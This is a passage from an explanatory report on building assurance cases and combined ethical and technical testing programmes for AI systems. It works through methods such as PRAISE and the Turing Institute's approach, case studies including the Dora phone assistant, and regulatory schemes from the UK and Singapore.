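| Evidence | A test on 630 people with the disease in each group | The photographs came from a hospital with a better camera |

The strategy explains why the smaller claims, if true, would establish the larger one. Writers sometimes skip it, and the reader then has to guess why the evidence is enough. Feakins and colleagues, for example, criticise a framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

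*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several kinds of strategy, including arguing that a system compares well with something else and arguing that it follows recognised standards. The clinic could argue that the system treats ethnic groups more equally than the clinic's ophthalmologists do, but it would then need the ophthalmologists' error rates too.

Even a good assurance case is not a proof, because new information can defeat any step. If the clinic buys a new camera, its test results may no longer apply, even though nobody has found a mistake in them. Doubts also add up. If a top claim depends on six smaller claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

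### The Turing Institute's method

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, developed a method called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance with the University of York. Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*. A team chooses a goal, such as fairness, and writes claims that spell out what the goal means for its project. It then attaches evidence to each claim and draws the resulting argument with a free online tool. If the goal is an explainable system, one claim might be that trained staff can explain how the system works, and the evidence might be a survey of those staff.

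Breaking a broad claim into smaller ones can expose uneven errors that a good average hides. In an example from Burr and colleagues, a diagnostic tool is right for 98 of 100 patients, but the two it gets wrong are the only members of a second patient group. A claim about each group would reveal this, though two patients are too few to estimate an error rate.

The method covers the whole life of a project, including decisions that a final fairness test wouldn't explain. Burr and colleagues use the example of a system that predicts high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. Its developers trained it on records from Bradford, in northern England. Where a patient's body mass index was missing, they filled in the average from other patients. They chose algorithms common in diabetes research and used their software's default accuracy measures.

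A fairness case would have to justify each of these choices, even though none is obviously unfair. For example, one ethnic group might tend to develop diabetes at a lower weight and also have more missing records. Filling the gaps with the average would then make its members look heavier than they are, which could distort their predictions. Testing each group separately might reveal the error, but a record of how the team filled the gaps would help somebody find the cause.

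Burr and colleagues also helped a team draft a fairness case for a heart-imaging tool that maps scar tissue. Researchers use the tool, but clinics don't yet use it for diagnosis. The team made six claims.

| Claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reduces differences between operators | A study found consistent results across users and occasions | Results can be consistently wrong |
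| Its images help patients take part in decisions | None | Surveys or interviews with patients |
| Its interface is intuitive | The team wrote a protocol with clinicians | Formal tests with users |
| Clinicians can easily get and run it | The code is public and free to use | A check that clinicians can run it |
| It doesn't need expensive computers | The team is still choosing a measure | Measurements |
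| It does not discriminate between patient groups | Women supplied 42% of the input data | Accuracy tests on a diverse set of patients |

The last claim is closest to what most people mean by fairness, and its evidence is weak. Balanced data may help a model work equally well for women and men, but confirming that requires measuring its errors for each group. The best-supported claims, about consistency and public code, are little help in judging whether the model discriminates. Four of the six claims have some evidence, but that count makes the case look better than it is.

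Burr and colleagues describe the case as "clearly incomplete" and say that drafting it helped the team think about fairness. Drafting it also gave the team a usable list of work to do. The gaps in the case would have been harder to notice in a report that described only the tests the team had done.

### An argument about who gains and who loses

A team using the Turing method decides for itself what fairness means. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) offer a more prescriptive template, PRAISE, in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. Its top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended setting, is ethically acceptable. They define "ethically acceptable" to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use the system.

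This definition comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, particularly from T. M. Scanlon. The word "reasonably" matters because someone will object to almost any decision. A company can't block a system just because it would earn less, but people who would bear the risks so that others could profit have a good objection.

The team fills in three tables, with entries for each affected group. Porter and colleagues use an imaginary robotaxi service as their example.

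- **Benefits.** The team records what kind of benefit each group gets, how likely it is and how much it matters. Passengers might get easier travel, and pedestrians safer streets.
- **Residual risks.** The team records how likely and how severe each one is. They include collisions, lost privacy and lost work for human taxi drivers.
- **Limits on autonomy.** The team considers whether the system manipulates or deceives people, whether they can consent to it or stop it, and whether it acts on considerations they would endorse. A woman travelling alone at night may not want her robotaxi to pick up a drunken stag party.

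A conventional safety case is part of the argument about harm, which produces the second table. Engineers identify the ways a robotaxi could injure someone, estimate how likely and severe each is, and show that their controls work. Their conclusion supports the claim that the service causes no unjustified harm, and the risks they couldn't remove go into the table with the privacy and employment risks.

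This changes what the safety evidence has to cover. Suppose the engineers show that collisions are acceptably rare, but most of the remaining risk falls on wheelchair users crossing the road. That evidence could be enough for a safety case about the overall collision rate, but PRAISE also requires the team to find out what wheelchair users get in return, which may be nothing if the taxis can't carry wheelchairs.

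The team compares the three tables in what Porter and colleagues call the justice argument. It first applies three rules adapted from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. No group may bear only risk, a group that bears risk for minimal benefit must get compensation, and nobody directly exposed to the system may have their autonomy unduly limited. If the team can't fix a breach of these rules, it should not deploy the system. For example, taxi drivers who would lose their jobs might need retraining or other work before the service could go ahead.

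Next, the team checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. Finally, the team meets with the affected groups or their representatives, and together they adjust the plan until everyone can accept the distribution without an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop powerful participants from dominating the meeting.

They acknowledge that the template lacks methods for measuring many of its entries, such as psychological harm or limits on autonomy. The template also doesn't settle how widely to look for affected people, who could include future generations or the miners who extract minerals for the hardware. A team could make an unfair system look acceptable by counting only the people closest to the product.

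### The Dora case

Dora, an AI system made by Ufonia, phones patients and asks about their symptoms. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports the first application of PRAISE to a real system, Dora. At the time, 12 NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England, had commissioned Dora. Its best-studied use was identifying which patients needed to speak to a clinician after cataract surgery.

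Kaas and colleagues don't write out every step of their argument, but the part about fairness to patients can be reconstructed as follows.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Using Dora for follow-up calls is ethically acceptable |
| Supporting claim | Its benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly spread |
| Claim about risk | Its errors do not fall unfairly on some patients |
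| Claim about performance | It recognises patients who need a clinician about equally well in every group |
| Evidence | Its recommendations usually agreed with an ophthalmologist's |

The argument is weakest between the last two rows. Dora flagged 94% of the patients who an ophthalmologist thought needed attention, and cleared 86% of the others. The ophthalmologist did not know what Dora had recommended, so this is good evidence of Dora's overall accuracy. But Kaas and colleagues report no error rates by accent, age, hearing or any other patient characteristic, although they list bias as a risk.

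The study was also small. The 95% interval for the 94% figure runs from 85% to 98%, which suggests that about 65 patients needed attention and Dora missed about four of them. If ten of those 65 patients had a strong accent and all four missed cases were among those ten, Dora would have caught 60% of the cases in that group and 100% of the others, and the overall figure would still be 94%.

The safety evidence doesn't close this gap. Ufonia carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part of a system could fail and what would follow, and hospitals must meet NHS clinical safety standards. Kaas and colleagues reasonably cite these as evidence that risks to patients' health and data are under control. Supporting the fairness claim would require testing whether particular failures, such as mishearing a symptom, happen more often to some patients than others.

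Another gap in the evidence is patients who don't complete a call. In a review of 1,015 calls, 742 patients answered and finished, and 445 of them no longer needed an appointment, which is 60% of completed calls but 44% of all calls. If people with hearing loss or memory problems were more likely to be among the other 273, a test based on completed calls would make Dora look fairer than it is.

Some patients don't get a call from Dora because they can't speak English or have a cognitive impairment. Kaas and colleagues suggest that these patients may still benefit, since Dora frees clinicians' time. In one cataract service, the average time to follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four. But the average could fall even if only Dora's patients were seen sooner. The hospital could check this by comparing how long the excluded patients waited before and after it started using Dora.

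The case also raised a less obvious problem for clinicians, who might gain time for more skilled work but might also see only difficult cases, lose opportunities to train, or take the blame when Dora makes a mistake. Individual clinicians usually can't refuse to use Dora, and they have less power to intervene once it has a list of patients, because it can call 80 at once. The team concluded that clinicians might bear a disproportionate share of the risk.

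Even so, the team found no clear breach of the three rules, assuming the limits on autonomy were not "undue". It noted that NHS clinicians already have little say over many procedures, so Dora's effect might not be disproportionate. This is a weak defence, because the same reasoning would justify each new system taking away a little more control. Kaas and colleagues treat the question as open.

Most of the people who judged whether anyone could reasonably object were not themselves at risk. The paper's six authors, three of them from Ufonia, ran the four workshops themselves and planned to involve patient representatives and frontline clinicians later. They suggested that patients could choose a human call or have a number to ring, and that hospitals or Ufonia could reinvest some of their gains in extra support. An economic analysis had put the savings at about £2,550 for 92 patients, or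 £28 each, which gives some idea of what a hospital could spend on this. The paper doesn't report any change to the service.

### E-LENS and the BIG argument

Two approaches from 2025 combine ethics and safety engineering in different ways. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) starts from what users require of a system. It uses System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety method in which engineers begin with an unacceptable loss and work backwards to the events that could cause it.

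For transparency, one loss is that nobody can explain the system's decisions. A wrong explanation is a hazard that could lead to this loss, and developers could cause it by generating explanations from unsuitable data. Zhou and Chen therefore require the data used to check explanations to resemble the data the system will process in use. To verify this, they specify black-box testing, in which testers examine a system's behaviour without looking inside it.

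This lets a reviewer trace each requirement back to a harm, but a traceable requirement can still be too weak. The same example also requires the system to display how faithful its explanations are, meaning how well they reflect what drove the output. That requirement sets no minimum score, so a system could meet it by displaying a very low one.

Zhou and Chen apply the method to software that shortlists job applicants. They define users as people who rely on AI to inform their decisions, which would mean the recruiters. Their model of who depends on whom leaves out members of the public, who would presumably include rejected applicants. The example does require the software to be free from gender bias, but a process that starts from users' requirements could easily miss what applicants want, such as a way to correct a mistake.

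An ethics validator reviews the developer's answers and sends back unsatisfactory ones until all are acceptable, and a regulator then does the same. This gives the developer outside scrutiny, but the process as described has no step for the validator to reject the system permanently, so a persistent developer might eventually find wording that passes. Zhou and Chen describe how the process would work for the hiring software but report no measured results.

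*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument that starts from the whole system and its effects on everyone. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the argument addresses safety alongside other ethical issues, combines social and technical evidence, and builds on established safety practice. According to the University of York's *The BIG Argument*, it joins PRAISE to two existing York methods, one for autonomous systems in complex environments and one for the machine learning inside them.

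The machine-learning method could organise the evidence that Dora understands what patients say. The method for autonomous systems could cover the whole call, including what happens if the line drops or a patient describes an emergency. PRAISE would then use both sets of evidence to assess who gains and who bears the remaining risk. An error rate by accent would be useful at all three levels, so the people making the ethical argument would know to ask for it if the machine-learning team had never measured it.

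| Approach | Starting point | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance | A goal the team chooses | Makes missing evidence visible | The team decides what the goal means |
| PRAISE | Everyone affected | Compares gains and losses between groups | Has few measures for many of them |
| E-LENS | Users' requirements | Traces each requirement to a harm | May overlook people who aren't users |
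| BIG | The whole system | Connects technical tests to ethical claims | Needs several kinds of expertise |

### What a single argument can hide

A single argument can reveal a trade-off that separate reports would miss. A safety report on Dora would be unlikely to mention that clinicians can't refuse to use it, or a cost report to mention who gets blamed for its mistakes. Considering these facts together in the workshops showed that the people with the least control might carry much of the responsibility.

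But a long list of benefits can distract readers from a serious harm. Dora's benefits include convenience for patients, savings for hospitals and profit for Ufonia, and there is no common unit for weighing them against a missed complication. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If reviewers judge by overall impression, several small advantages may outweigh one harm that the people who suffer it would never accept.

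PRAISE guards against this by ruling out some trades, since no benefit to hospitals can justify a group that bears only risk. E-LENS has a similar rule for transparency. A system that fails on traceability, communication or explainability fails on transparency as a whole. Such rules stop a good score in one area from cancelling a bad score in another.

But the rules depend on how the team divides people into groups. In the summary of the Dora case, "patients" are one group, and they clearly benefit. If patients who need an interpreter were a separate group, the team would have to show that they gain something, and its only evidence would be the shorter average wait. So a developer can satisfy the rule against groups that bear only risk by making the groups larger. A reviewer should ask for a separate row for people the system serves badly or can't serve at all.

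### Persuasive cases for bad systems

A developer can write a convincing case for a bad system without lying, by choosing a narrow top claim, describing a setting where the system works well, and picking the evidence that looks best. A very long case can also hide an important gap.

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only justifies a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for the most advanced AI models risk becoming paper safety, because they mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks throughout the design, and that a lack of crashes in testing would not be enough. A fairness case written the week before a trial has the same weakness, because by then it is expensive to collect better data and the author has a strong incentive to explain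 away any problems.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further and worries that writing safety cases would damage researchers' thinking. Greenblatt would rather they concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Safety engineers do want the method to work this way, but even with a good method, a researcher whose job is to argue that a product is safe may stop looking for evidence that it isn't.

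One remedy is an independent challenger who can see the underlying data. The challenger's independence is hard to protect if the developer pays for the review and can choose not to publish it, as some New York employers did with their hiring audits. A public body considering a purchase could instead appoint the challenger and make the review a condition of the contract.

Another remedy is to include evidence against the top claim. Some researchers propose that regulators read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but reviewers might still learn something from an opposing argument. An easier version is a list of unresolved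 doubts. Dora's list might begin with "no error rates by accent", followed by the name of the person who will measure them and a date.

Developers can also publish their cases, as the Turing Institute's tool encourages. The heart-imaging team published a case with obvious gaps, which makes its other claims more credible. A company selling a product has more to lose by admitting gaps. Readers will mostly see the good cases if publication is voluntary, but making it compulsory may lead lawyers to remove the doubts. A buyer could reduce this problem by requiring every case to list its known gaps, because an empty list would look suspicious.

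### Whether assurance cases improve decisions

The evidence that assurance cases improve decisions comes from case studies. The closest to a broad evaluation is Liberati and colleagues' study of safety cases at several healthcare sites, summarised by Burr and colleagues. It found that the cases gave teams a wider view of risk and new ways to think about managing it. But the work took time and scarce skills, the quality of the cases varied, and some findings were unwelcome, especially those that could make senior leaders liable. The study concerned patient safety, and Burr and colleagues caution that its findings may not apply to fairness.

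Porter and colleagues would consider PRAISE an early success if teams can use it, if it reveals issues that other methods miss, and if it leads to concrete changes that make a system's effects fairer. The Dora workshops met the first condition. Participants believed the workshops also met the second, but no other team examined the same facts with a different method for comparison. The third remains unproven because the workshops ended with suggestions rather than changes.

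Much of this work also comes from a small group of researchers. Ibrahim Habli of the University of York co-authored PRAISE, the Dora study, the Turing Institute report, the BIG argument and the critique by Feakins and colleagues. That doesn't make the work wrong, and the critique shows that its authors take the problem of bad safety cases seriously. But an evaluation by people who did not develop the methods would be more convincing.

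Researchers could test whether assurance cases help reviewers find flaws by giving them the same test results for an AI system, either in an ordinary folder or as an assurance case, with a serious flaw, such as a missing group, hidden in the evidence. If 50% of reviewers found the flaw in the folder and 70% found it in the assurance case, about 93 reviewers in each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment should include both good and bad systems, so that researchers could also see whether a well-written case makes reviewers more likely to approve a system they should reject.

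## Running ethical checks and technical tests in one trial programme

An organisation can gather the evidence for an assurance case through two separate reviews, one technical and one ethical, or through a joint trial programme. In a joint programme, both teams use the same test data and the same risk register, which lists what could go wrong and who is dealing with it. They also share gates, points where the trial stops until one named person decides whether it may continue.

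### One schedule for both kinds of check

The UK government's testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, is a useful model because it treats ethical goals as qualities to test alongside technical ones. It lists 21 quality attributes, with fairness, safety and ethical compliance in the same group as security. Boban recommends bias audits and checks against equality law for fairness, and worst-case scenarios for safety. Ethical compliance calls for a checklist, an ethics panel and pass/fail criteria. A project has seven phases, from planning to monitoring after launch, and teams consider each of these three attributes in three of them.

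The results go on one scorecard. In the framework's example, a system meets its targets for accuracy and speed, passes on fairness after a fix, and has two security vulnerabilities. The framework requires teams to fix any ethical or safety problem, or get the project's governing body to accept it explicitly, because with so many attributes a manager could easily count the passes and overlook a serious failure.

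Suppose a council wants to try a chatbot that takes repair reports from its tenants and sends emergencies, such as gas leaks, to an on-call engineer. Its risk register might include these entries:

| Risk | Evidence | Limit | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misses emergencies | Past emergency reports | Under 6% missed overall | Head of repairs |
| It misses more of those written in limited English | The same reports, with extra ones in limited English | A gap under 3 percentage points | Equality officer |
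| Staff can't switch it off quickly | A timed drill | 10 minutes | IT manager |
| Tenants don't know they can phone instead | Questions to tenants who have tried it | 90% know | Tenant liaison officer |
| The council shouldn't use a chatbot for this | Consultation, costs and alternatives | None: needs a recorded decision | Director of housing |

A shared register helps because fixing one problem can cause another. If the chatbot sends engineers to too many dripping taps, the technical team might raise the threshold for an emergency. The chatbot would then miss more real emergencies, and perhaps more of those reported in limited English. If the ethics panel had already finished its work, its results would describe the old version of the chatbot. In a joint programme, changing the threshold would reopen the first two entries.

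The teams also need to plan the test data together. Suppose the technical team drew 1,060 reports of past emergencies at random, and a tenth were in limited English. The full sample would be large enough to estimate the overall miss rate, but the roughly 106 reports in limited English would be too few to measure a gap of a few percentage points between the two groups. With 530 reports from each group, the teams could measure both the overall rate and the gap without increasing the total. The technical team would then have to weight the results so that reports in limited English counted for a tenth of the overall rate rather than half.

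If developers keep adjusting the chatbot until the gap disappears on these 1,060 shared reports, good results on them no longer show how it will treat new ones. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) guards against this by requiring three separate sets of data. Developers train a model on one and test it on another, and a separate team uses the third to verify its performance. The council could have its equality officer and an outside tester hold the final set.

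The director of housing would make the decision at each gate. At the first, before the council bought anything, the director would decide whether to use a chatbot at all. At the second, before any tenant used it, the director would see the test results, the shutdown drill and the pre-trial review. A third gate, a few weeks into the trial, would cover problems that past reports couldn't reveal, such as tenants giving up halfway through. The framework also suggests measuring how often staff override a system, because frequent overrides might show that they don't trust it.

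### When separate reviews meet only at sign-off

Suppose instead that the technical team finished its tests and the ethics panel first saw the results two weeks before launch. The panel might ask for the miss rate on reports in limited English and learn that the team had only 106 suitable reports. Finding another 424 could take months. The council would already have signed a contract and trained its staff, so the panel would be under pressure to accept a promise to check the miss rate later.

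One advantage of separate reviews is that they help keep the ethics panel independent. A panel that works with the developers every week may start to care about their deadline, and people find it harder to criticise colleagues they like. The council could get most of the benefits of a joint programme by sharing the data, register and dates, while letting the panel report to the director without going through the developers.

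For large or ethically risky projects, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 similarly recommends an ethics manager who works with the safety and quality managers, plus an independent check on the project's ethics. The safety manager may also serve as ethics manager if competent and independent enough. Giving one person both roles would save money and avoid contradictory advice, but a safety manager might overlook harms that no safety standard mentions.

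### Turning an ethical risk into a pass mark

Boban advises teams to "treat ethics as testable risk" by writing scenarios, such as a system unfairly denying someone a service, into their test plans. The concern that tenants with limited English might get a worse service is too vague to test, so the council first has to choose a particular harm, such as a missed emergency. It then has to decide whom to compare, what data to use, and what happens if the chatbot fails.

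The limit needs careful wording. In the framework's example scorecard, a system passes on fairness because it has "no significant disparity >3%". This could mean three percentage points or a relative difference of 3%, and "significant" could mean statistically significant or large enough to matter. The council could instead start the trial only if the results show, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot's miss rate is less than three percentage points higher for reports in limited English than for other reports.

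This wording puts the burden of proof on the chatbot, so a good chatbot could fail just because the test was too small. If it really misses 4% of emergencies in both groups, the number of reports needed from each group for an 80% chance of passing is:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.04 \times 0.96}{0.03^2} \approx 530$$

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 95% confidence and the 80% chance, respectively, while 0.03 is the limit. Halving the limit would quadruple the number of reports needed, so a council that wants a strict fairness standard has to plan for the extra reports.

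Suppose the chatbot then misses 21 of the 530 ordinary reports (4.0%) and 29 of the 530 in limited English (5.5%), a gap of 1.5 percentage points. With 530 reports in each group, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 3.7 points, so the chatbot fails the fairness test. Its weighted overall miss rate is 4.1%, and the data rule out anything above about 5.4%, so it passes the safety test. A council with only the safety result would have started the trial.

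The gap also can't be the only limit, because equal errors can still be dangerous.

Choosing three points rather than one or five is still a judgement, and firms have the same difficulty setting a threshold for accuracy. In the *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or 95% was necessary, and whether AI should match human performance or be much better.

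JSP 936 allows a version of matching human performance called "Globally At Least Equivalent", in which a new system has to do at least as well as the one it replaces. An overall comparison could hide a fairness problem. If the council's call handlers miss 5% of emergencies in both groups, a chatbot with the rates above would be an improvement overall but slightly worse for tenants with limited English. The council can avoid this by comparing performance separately for each group.

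### Questions that have no pass mark

Some ethical questions can't be turned into a test. Suppose a supplier offers to add a feature that listens to tenants' voices when they phone and estimates whether they are exaggerating. The council could measure how often the feature was right and whether it was equally accurate for everyone. Even if it passed both tests, it could still be wrong for a landlord to use it on people asking for heating repairs.

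To help with such a decision, the council could find out how much exaggeration costs, whether a cheaper method would reduce it, and how tenants feel about the idea. But the percentage of tenants in favour would not settle the matter, because the people most affected might be a small minority.

A programme built around testable risks can easily neglect these questions, because an entry without a number looks unfinished and somebody may delete it. The council's register therefore includes one entry that calls for a decision instead of a limit. The director should make that decision at the first gate, because it will be hard to say no after a year of successful testing. If the answer is no, the council also has no reason to pay for the tests.

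JSP 936 has a procedure for part of this. For AI with a major risk or above, staff should record why they chose AI over existing technology and have the reasons agreed at the appropriate level. The policy also rules out AI for uses that are too hard to assure. Assessors still have to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harm to each group of people, including civilians and the targets of military action, but the ministry at least makes somebody responsible for that judgement.

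### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singaporean government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation believed that tests of general-purpose language models were not enough, because a hospital or bank connects a model to its own data and systems, and each connection can fail. A hospital may also tolerate far fewer invented facts than a company using the same model for an internal helpdesk.

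The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists five ground rules. Each application had to use at least one language model or multimodal model, and had to be live or on its way to going live. An outside organisation had to do the testing, and had to test the whole application, not only the model. The fifth rule limited the exercise to technical testing, "not process compliance".

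These rules produced independent tests of real products, which many impact assessments lack. But they did not require a fairness test, so a company could take part without finding out whether its application worked equally well for different groups. The rules also did not require anyone to decide whether the use was justified.

The pilot also contributed to a starter kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. When the foundation reported on the pilot, the kit covered four risks (hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack) but not fairness. A test for undesirable content might catch a chatbot that insults an ethnic group, but not one that politely gives some people worse answers. The council's chatbot could do well on all four risks and still miss more emergencies when people describe them in limited English.

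According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants wanted more training, common standards, accreditation for testers and cheaper access to testing tools. They hoped that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. This would be valuable for fairness tests, where the choice of metric can reverse the result. Some of the people asking for accreditation and more testing are employed by companies that sell testing, but they may still be right.

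Several participants also wanted business leaders, subject experts and compliance staff to be involved in testing. These participants had just completed mostly technical exercises, so their view is a good argument for joint programmes, but it is still only an opinion because the pilot had no comparison group.

### AI Live Testing in UK finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, runs a scheme called AI Live Testing that helps firms test AI under live conditions. Before the scheme began, 67 organisations commented on the plan, 15 of them regulated firms. The FCA reports that respondents saw a lack of guidance on how to apply and measure principles such as fairness and safety. A few wanted the scheme to develop ways of measuring the fairness of language models, particularly for vulnerable customers. Britain's medicines regulator runs a comparable sandbox for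 AI medical devices.

The first group had seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* describes early uses such as helping people resolve debts, giving financial advice and handling complaints. A second group of eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, started in April 2026. The FCA (2026) listed uses including explaining credit scores, detecting money laundering and letting AI agents make payments. Advai, a specialist company, provides technical support.

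Live testing can find problems that tests on past data would miss, such as customers who misunderstand an AI adviser's answer and take on the wrong debt. It also exposes real people to those problems, so safeguards matter more than in a laboratory. The firms applied to take part and the FCA selected them, so they are probably more confident in their systems than the average firm. Good results from them wouldn't show how the rest of the industry behaves.

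The testing is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation would be most useful if it reported how many firms measured outcomes for different groups of customers, what gaps they found and whether anyone changed or stopped a system as a result.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from AI Live Testing and partly from the FCA's supervision of firms. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, identifies three areas of focus: vulnerable customers and the FCA's Consumer Duty, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The guidance therefore covers both ethical and technical concerns. Its examples can help a firm plan its tests, but they don't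 show how common good practice is or whether customers benefit from it.

The guidance also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). This matters for fairness because a bank often buys its model from another company. Respondents to the FCA's plan complained that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases in their training data. A bank can still measure the results for its own customers, but if it finds a gap between groups, it may be unable to identify the cause or fix it.

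Some respondents also reported that it was often hard to establish who was responsible for an AI model after its launch. Under UK rules, senior managers in finance can be personally accountable for failures in their area, and a few respondents thought uncertainty about what counts as "reasonable steps" made managers reluctant to approve AI. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that the October guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Naming one person to decide at each gate works better if that person knows what evidence would be enough.

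### Defence policy and its yearly statements

British defence policy goes further than the other two programmes in making ethical checks compulsory. Under JSP 936, in force since November 2024, every AI project needs an ethical risk assessment at the start and another whenever a material change alters its risks. The risk rating from the assessment determines who must approve the project, and the riskiest uses may go to ministers. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, staff must halt the system safely until they can manage the risk.

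The rating has a similar weakness to the one in Australia's impact assessment. It assumes that the safeguards are in place "and working as intended", so a team that is too optimistic about them will give itself a low rating and have a more junior approver. The ministry could reduce this problem by having someone outside the team test the main safeguard before it accepts the rating.

Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its board must also send a senior official an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements. Seventeen organisations had appointed an officer, including the Army and the UK Hydrographic Office. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority reported that they were not yet using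 AI.

The ministry says its work is at "a formative stage". The most significant challenge in all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified people. This shortage threatens the whole policy in practice, because the quality of an ethical risk assessment depends on the person doing it, and the same few experts may have to advise the developers, check their work and train everyone else.

UK Ministry of Defence officials also concluded that each organisation's governance matched its level of AI activity. That conclusion relies on what the organisations reported about themselves, and the published summary gives no results for individual systems. Readers can't tell how many ethical assessments led to a change, or whether anyone used the power to halt a system. Some of this may have to stay secret, but the ministry could probably publish totals without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

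The senior officers make sure that their organisation has suitable procedures and that serious concerns reach the right people, but they are not responsible for assuring individual systems. A yearly statement can therefore be accurate about an organisation's procedures while one of its systems performs badly for some groups. Singapore's pilot had the opposite limitation, since it tested individual applications but not the procedures around them.

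### When safety, privacy and fairness conflict

Some aims will conflict even in a well-run joint programme. Suppose the council adds a filter to its chatbot to block abusive messages and protect the staff who read them. Tenants send 9,000 messages in standard English and 1,000 in a dialect, and 1% of each group are abusive. The filter sometimes misclassifies dialect as abuse.

| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
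|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages blocked, out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless messages blocked, standard English | 89 (1%) | 27 (0.3%) |
| Harmless messages blocked, dialect | 50 (5%) | 15 (1.5%) |

Loosening the filter lets through 97 more harmless messages and 20 more abusive ones. This helps dialect speakers, but the filter is still five times as likely to block their harmless messages as other people's. The filter has become fairer if the council judges it by the difference between the two groups' rates, which has fallen from 4 percentage points to 1.2, but not if it uses the ratio, which hasn't changed.

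The filter can also endanger people. If it blocks a message from a tenant who swears while reporting a gas leak, an emergency could be missed. If one team tested the filter and another tested the emergency detection, neither might notice the problem.

The council can avoid most of this conflict if the strict filter hides the messages it flags behind a warning and passes them to a trained member of staff, instead of blocking them. That person would read 229 of every 10,000 messages (90 abusive and 139 harmless). Dialect speakers would still wait longer on average, and the reader would still see some abuse, but no emergency message would be lost. This takes staff time, but a council might prefer that to choosing between its tenants and its employees.

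Privacy can also conflict with fairness testing. To check whether the chatbot treats ethnic groups equally, the council needs data on tenants' ethnicity, which it may not hold or may not have permission to use for this purpose. Deleting sensitive data protects people from its misuse, but it also prevents them from showing that a system treats them badly.

Privacy rules can also hide results after a test. Organisations often withhold small counts so that nobody can identify the individuals behind them. If the council publishes no count below ten and the chatbot misses 4% of emergencies in every group, the report would include the 80 misses in a group with 2,000 emergencies but omit the eight in a group with 200. It would therefore leave out the smallest groups, whose results are already the most uncertain.

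Some respondents to the FCA suggested using synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) where real data are scarce or raise privacy concerns. Synthetic data can help check that a system handles unusual cases without crashing, but they are much less reliable as evidence of fairness because they contain only the patterns that somebody built into them. If the council doesn't know how different groups describe a gas leak, it can't generate realistic examples. JSP 936 adds that AI can respond to features of data that people don't notice, so records that look convincing to a reviewer may still be unsuitable for a test.

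A better option is to let an independent body hold the sensitive data. It could match tenants' ethnicity to the chatbot's results and tell the council only the miss rate for each group, with an uncertainty range. The council could also ask tenants to volunteer their ethnicity for use only in the test. Volunteers may differ from other tenants, and people with the most reason to distrust the council may be the least likely to volunteer, so the council should report how many declined.

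Transparency can also conflict with security, as it does in the UK's public records of algorithmic tools. JSP 936 accepts that staff will sometimes have good reasons to withhold information, but asks them to find another way to give people enough understanding. For example, a reviewer with security clearance could publish a verdict without the details.

### Who settles a conflict

These programmes mostly settle conflicts by specifying who decides, and they give that person little guidance on what to decide. Under JSP 936, the senior officer must ensure that staff identify and manage any trade-off between ethical risk and military effectiveness, and the ministry expects the right balance to vary by use. The UK testing framework leaves the choice to the staff who sign off a remaining disparity. The FCA expects firms to apply its existing rules, which LawFuel reports they have found difficult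 in new situations.

Leaving room for judgement makes sense because a gap that is tolerable in a film recommender could be fatal in an emergency service. But two similar councils could then reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot without having to explain the difference. Singapore's participants wanted standards linked to official policy where possible. This would make decisions more consistent, though officials would still have to agree on the policy.

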